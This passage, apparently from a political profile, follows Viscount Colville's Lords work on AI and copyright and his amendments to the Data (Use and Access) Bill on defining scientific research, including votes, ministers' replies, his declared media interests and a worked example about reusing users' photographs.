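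The government answered the main points on 18 March, in the report that Parliament had required. It dropped its preference for the opt-out exception, as the Law Gazette reported, but did not commit to a disclosure law. Piracy Monitor's *UK Parliament de-recommends copyright protection exception for AI, policy work ongoing* quotes a statement from that day in which Kendall cited the committee in support of taking time to get the policy right.

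On 26 March 2026, Colville complained that ministers were going to "sit on their hands" and watch how transparency rules worked in other countries (Hansard, *AI Growth Lab*, 2026). Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that the government was working on digital replicas, the labelling of AI material and ways for creators to control their work online.

In May, ministers formally replied to the committee and confirmed the March position. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), Keeley welcomed the end of the opt-out plan, which she thought unworkable and unfair to individual rights holders. She said the government now had to create the conditions for a licensing market.

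The committee wanted protection against unauthorised digital replicas, which imitate a particular person's face or voice, and against harmful outputs "in the style of" an artist, which may imitate their way of working without copying any one piece. The government had announced a consultation that seemed to cover only replicas, so on 13 July Colville asked whether the minister would deal with style as well. Hansard's *Employment* (2026) records that she said she would check the consultation's precise scope and reply to him. Deciding which imitations of style to restrict is the harder problem, because copyright protects particular works and artists have always borrowed from each other's styles.

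On 16 July, a member, probably Colville, asked why the minister had not committed in principle to a legal duty of transparency for commercial AI developers. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she replied that the government had set out its approach in March and would take its plans forward "over the summer and beyond", but she did not say why there was no commitment. An online archive of the debate attributes the question to Colville. The archive sometimes puts other members' words under his name, but he had pressed the same point in March.

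### A producer among the regulators

As a working producer, Colville may have had a personal stake in what the committee examined. Its recent subjects include the renewal of the BBC's charter and Sky's proposed purchase of ITV's broadcasting business. Both could affect how much broadcasters spend on programmes, and so how much work producers get.

The Lords code of conduct allows this, because the House is supposed to benefit from its members' outside experience. Members must enter their relevant interests in a public register and declare them when they speak on a related subject. An interest is relevant if a reasonable member of the public might think it would influence the member. Members may not accept payment for promoting someone's cause in Parliament.

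Colville's declarations in debates follow his career. In January 2019 he declared that he was a series producer for the Smithsonian Channel and CNN, and that April that he was making programmes for CNN at Raw TV. In 2021 he described himself as a former BBC producer of 25 years who now freelanced for British and American channels. He later declared a series on Ukraine before speaking in a debate about protection for journalists (Parallel Parliament, *16 Viscount Colville of Culross debates involving the Home Office*). In January 2026 he said he had worked for all five public service broadcasters (Hansard, *UK Streaming and Cinema Sector*, 2026).

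Members also declare their interests for each inquiry. For the media literacy inquiry, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Declarations of interest as of July 2025* (2025) lists Colville as a freelance television producer who had been developing programmes for the Scottish broadcaster STV since 2022. His television work therefore continued after the last job listed on his Parliament page.

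He has also been an officer of the all-party groups on the BBC, Channel 4, ITV and media freedom. These are informal groups of members interested in a subject. His roles in them show his sympathies, but they are not financial interests.

Declaring an interest lets other people take it into account, but does not remove it. Colville no longer worked for the BBC when he joined the committee in 2017, and better prominence for public service broadcasters would help the whole British production industry rather than one company. But someone who has spent a career in television may find the case for public service broadcasting more obvious than a viewer who pays the licence fee and watches YouTube would. Other members also had media backgrounds. In July 2025 the committee included a former editor of the Evening Standard and the chair of the Financial Times's appointments and complaints committee,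 while eight of its 13 members declared no relevant interests.

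## The attempt to limit AI companies' reuse of personal data, 2024 to 2025

Colville's longest effort to change a law concerned the definition of scientific research in the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which the government introduced in the Lords in October 2024. Clause 67 defined it as any research that can "reasonably be described as scientific", regardless of who paid for it or whether it was commercial. Colville thought AI companies could use this definition to train their products on people's data without asking their permission again.

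### What the research label allows

Under the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose can't normally reuse it for an incompatible one. It has to compare the new purpose with the original and consider what people would have expected. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, reuse for scientific research automatically counts as compatible, so the researcher doesn't have to make this comparison.

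The organisation still needs a lawful basis for using the data, such as a contract with the user or a "legitimate interest" that the user's interests don't outweigh. An exception also applies to data that people originally gave by consent. Chris Bryant, the data protection minister, told the Commons that calling work research does not exempt a company from the usual rules on such data, according to Westminster Brief, which republishes Hansard. But many online services rely on grounds other than consent, so the exception leaves plenty of data available for reuse.

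Ministers had taken the definition from the recitals, or explanatory passages, of the original EU regulation. Colville supported the aim. In the bill's first full debate, on 19 November 2024, he gave the example of researchers who collect data on a disease and want to study it again years later (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024)). He worried that developers could also describe work on a model's efficiency, capabilities or risks as science, and publish papers to support the claim. At a forum he had attended, people from technology companies admitted that they sometimes found scientific research hard to define. He also pointed to clause 77, which excused researchers from telling people about a new use of their data if that would take disproportionate effort. A company with data on millions of people might claim this exemption.

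His main example was Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which planned in 2024 to train its Llama models on users' posts. According to Hansard, he told the Lords that more than half a million people had reposted a hoax image that supposedly denied Meta permission to use their posts. Meta paused at the ICO's request, but Colville said it had started again by January 2025.

He contrasted this with AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps researchers look for new drugs. He considered AlphaFold clearly scientific and developed to proper ethical standards.

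Neither example fits the clause very well. Meta acted before the bill was law and relied on its legitimate interests, not on a claim to be doing research. Its conduct shows how much AI companies want personal data, but not that they need clause 67 to get it. AlphaFold learned from protein structures and sequences, so it hardly depended on personal data. It does show that a commercial company can do real science, which makes it difficult to distinguish scientific research from other work by who funds it.

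### The public interest test

Colville proposed four amendments at committee stage on 10 December. Two inserted the word "solely" to stop companies combining research with another purpose. This restriction might have applied to a project like AlphaFold if it had used personal data, since DeepMind's owner also hoped to make money from drug discovery. A third extended a public interest test that the clause applied only to public health studies. The fourth required ethical standards and supervision by an independent research ethics committee.

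Colville supported his amendments with an opinion from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions. The Supervisor had warned that the boundary between academic and private research was blurrier than ever. It thought the special rules for research should apply only to work that follows the ethics and methods of its field and aims to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing, rather than mainly serving private interests. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister, had not seen the passage he quoted but said she would look at it. Colville withdrew the amendments and asked for a meeting. Peers often withdraw amendments in committee and return later with the one they care about most.

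On 21 January 2025 he returned with only the public interest test, which added the words "and that is conducted in the public interest" to the definition. He answered the objection that nobody could say what this meant by citing existing ICO guidance, as Parallel Parliament records. Researchers could point to any clear public benefit, but not merely to their own private interests.

The guidance both helped and hurt his argument. He read out one of its examples of a public benefit, providing "more efficient or more effective products and services for the public", which almost any AI company could claim to be doing.

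Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher who campaigns for children's safety online, gave a better example of the gap. She had asked three times whether a company's experiments on millions of children to find out what kept them online could count as science. The minister had written that the ICO would decide case by case.

Lord Vallance, the science minister, was standing in for Jones that evening. He argued that a public interest test would put a heavy burden on researchers. The House still passed the amendment by 258 votes to 138, according to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025).

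### The Frascati definition

The Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed the eight words. The bill then entered the stage known as ping-pong, in which it passes between the two Houses until they agree on its text. Colville accepted the removal but proposed a replacement, Amendment 43B, which resembled one that Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, had tabled.

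The first part defined scientific research as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to devise new applications of that knowledge. This definition came from the Frascati Manual, the OECD's guide for governments on measuring research and development. Under the second part, work would pass the bill's reasonableness test only if the people doing it followed appropriate ethical, legal and professional standards. UK Parliament provides the full text.

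Opening the debate on 12 May, Vallance said that anything that did not already count as scientific research would not count under the bill, and that the word "reasonably" tightened the test. He argued that a precise definition would add bureaucracy and "chill basic and curiosity-driven research".

Colville answered that the ICO already used the Frascati definition, so researchers would face nothing new. He also disputed that the reasonableness test was strict. In January he had complained that it left the decision to an ordinary person in the street. He now argued that a regulator would have to show that calling the work scientific was irrational, which is very hard to prove. He said more than 14 leading law firms had described the government's wording as a loosening or broadening of the definition (Parallel Parliament).

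His practical argument was that people who objected to a company's reuse of their data had to complain to the ICO, which could take too long to decide. He said the ICO dealt with only 12 per cent of data protection complaints within 90 days, against a target of 80 per cent. A company could finish training a model before the ICO reached a decision, and developers find it hard to identify one person's data inside a finished model. If the law included a definition, companies would have to consider it before they started training.

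Two scientists spoke against him, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*. Lord Winston, a Labour peer and a pioneer of fertility treatment, objected that devising applications is technology rather than science. He also said such an amendment would have stopped research on in vitro fertilisation, which many people once considered unethical. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher and Oxford engineer, described a study of how nurses on a Covid ward used data from wearable monitors. His team had needed more than 18 months to get permission to reuse the patients' data. He expected another test to create more paperwork in universities and drive some researchers to other work.

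Tarassenko's delay came from the existing rules on confidential health data, and he was arguing against "a further public interest test", which Colville had dropped. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat spokesman, pointed out that most other fields have no such controls. The IVF example is even weaker, because the amendment governed the special rules for reusing personal data, not permission to do research, and the early work on IVF did not depend on those rules.

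Vallance's point about curiosity-driven work deserved a better answer than it got. The Frascati wording joins new knowledge and new applications with an "and". Statisticians using the manual still count basic research with no application in view, but a court reading the same words in a statute might require both.

The amendment passed by 289 votes to 168, with Colville as one of the tellers, the members who count the votes. UK Parliament's figures show that his support had grown since January, but so had the opposition from his own benches:

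| Group | For, 21 January | Against, 21 January | For, 12 May | Against, 12 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 160 | 0 | 178 | 0 |
| Liberal Democrat | 54 | 0 | 62 | 0 |
| Crossbench | 28 | 3 | 34 | 18 |
| Labour | 0 | 133 | 0 | 144 |
| Bishops and others | 16 | 2 | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 258 | 138 | 289 | 168 |

Four crossbenchers who had supported the public interest test voted against the Frascati definition, while Lord Macpherson of Earl's Court opposed the test but voted for the definition. Colville would have lost both votes without Conservative support.

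### The Commons vote and the assurances

Two days later the Commons rejected the amendment by 304 votes to 68, according to *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM* (2025), a page on Beyond the Vote, a website that uses Parliament's voting data. The page's party breakdown adds up to one vote fewer on each side. The Conservatives, whose peers had carried the amendment in the Lords, did not vote.

Bryant told MPs that the Frascati Manual was useful but not designed as law. He argued that a researcher repeating someone else's experiment might have to prove that the work was "creative", and could face a large fine for getting it wrong. Colville had partly anticipated this objection on 12 May, when he argued that confirming or refuting a result, or even failing, adds to knowledge. His argument addressed the phrase "stock of knowledge" but not the word "creative".

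Onwurah was ready to drop the matter if Bryant would confirm that enabling the reuse of personal data for AI was not the "policy, intention or effect" of the bill. He replied that the bill created no new permission to reuse data for scientific research and did not give "blanket approval" for AI training to count as such research. This was a narrower promise than she had asked for, because a company could still argue that its own project qualified.

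Jones went a little further in the Lords on 19 May, after meeting Colville the previous week. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* records that she repeated there was no blanket approval and said the government did not intend to allow reuse for AI training except for genuine scientific research, judged by the criteria in the ICO's guidance. She said the ICO would revise that guidance, and she expected the new version to cover people's reasonable expectations when a company used their data to train a model. She also agreed with Clement-Jones that the standards needed an ethical basis.

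Colville had not tabled another amendment. In a short speech he thanked Jones, called the exemption "extraordinary" and asked the government to ensure the policy was enforced (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025)). He said people would lose trust if AI companies reused their data simply for "product enrichment and profit". The Lords then gave up Amendment 43B without a vote.

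He might have won a third vote, but it would have been harder. The Conservative spokesman, Viscount Camrose, said that day in the debate on AI and copyright that the government must eventually be allowed to pass its bill.

Peers still defied the Commons on copyright. Colville was a teller again that afternoon for an amendment by Kidron, which would have required AI developers to tell copyright owners which works they had used and how they had obtained them. It passed by 289 votes to 118, with only one crossbencher, Tarassenko, voting against it (UK Parliament). The Commons rejected it on 22 May by 195 votes to 124 (Beyond the Vote, 2025) and rejected a later version on 3 June by 317 to 185 (Beyond the Vote, *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F*, 2025). On 10 June MPs voted by 303 to 189 to offer their own changes instead (TheyWorkForYou, *House of Commons*, 2025). The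 final Act required the government to report on AI and copyright but imposed no disclosure duty on developers.

The bill became law on 19 June 2025. Stephenson Harwood's *Are we moving towards a more permissive UK framework for life sciences* quotes the definition of scientific research that took effect on 5 February 2026. This is the definition Colville had tried to change, and it includes neither the general public interest test nor the Frascati wording. The ICO has updated its research guidance, as Jones promised. But Privacy Laws & Business, a specialist publisher, describes the Act as broadening the rules for research "in some respects", which is closer to Colville's reading than to the government's. Colville's questions to ministers about training data in 2026 concerned copyright.

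### A test case: users' photographs

A photo-sharing company might want to train an image generator on pictures that its users uploaded for their friends, and then sell the generator. If it originally relied on the users' consent, rather than on its contract with them, it will normally have to ask them again, even if it labels the training as research.

The company might be adding newer photographs only to improve a product it already sells. Ministers would say nobody could reasonably call this scientific research. The Frascati definition would have made it easier to show that it wasn't, because the company would have had to show that it was trying to increase knowledge. The public interest test might have helped less, given the ICO's remark about more effective products.

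The question is harder if the engineers are also testing a new training method and plan to publish the results. They could reasonably argue that this is scientific research, since the Act allows research to be commercial. They could probably have argued the same under the Frascati definition, because they would be working systematically, producing knowledge and devising an application. Colville's first proposal, to add the word "solely", would have dealt with this mixture most directly, but he had dropped it after committee.

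Even with the label, the company needs a lawful basis, has to follow the safeguards for research and must treat its users fairly. Under section 71 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, compatibility with the original purpose does not by itself make the processing lawful. The company would struggle to claim that telling users took disproportionate effort when it could put a notice in its own app. These protections are substantial, as Bryant said, but the company is the first to judge whether it has complied with them.

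A user who disagrees still has to complain to the ICO, and would have had to under Colville's amendment too, because a definition would not have made the regulator any faster. If his figures were right, they supported hiring more ICO staff, or requiring the ICO's approval before training starts, at least as strongly as they supported his amendment.

A definition could make the company's lawyers more cautious at the beginning, when caution still helps. It would have the same effect on a university that wanted to use the photographs to study skin disease. Colville thought the university would already have the necessary paperwork, and often it would. But a company expecting to make millions from an image generator has a reason to take a legal risk, and a university research office doesn't, so the university might be the one to abandon its project.
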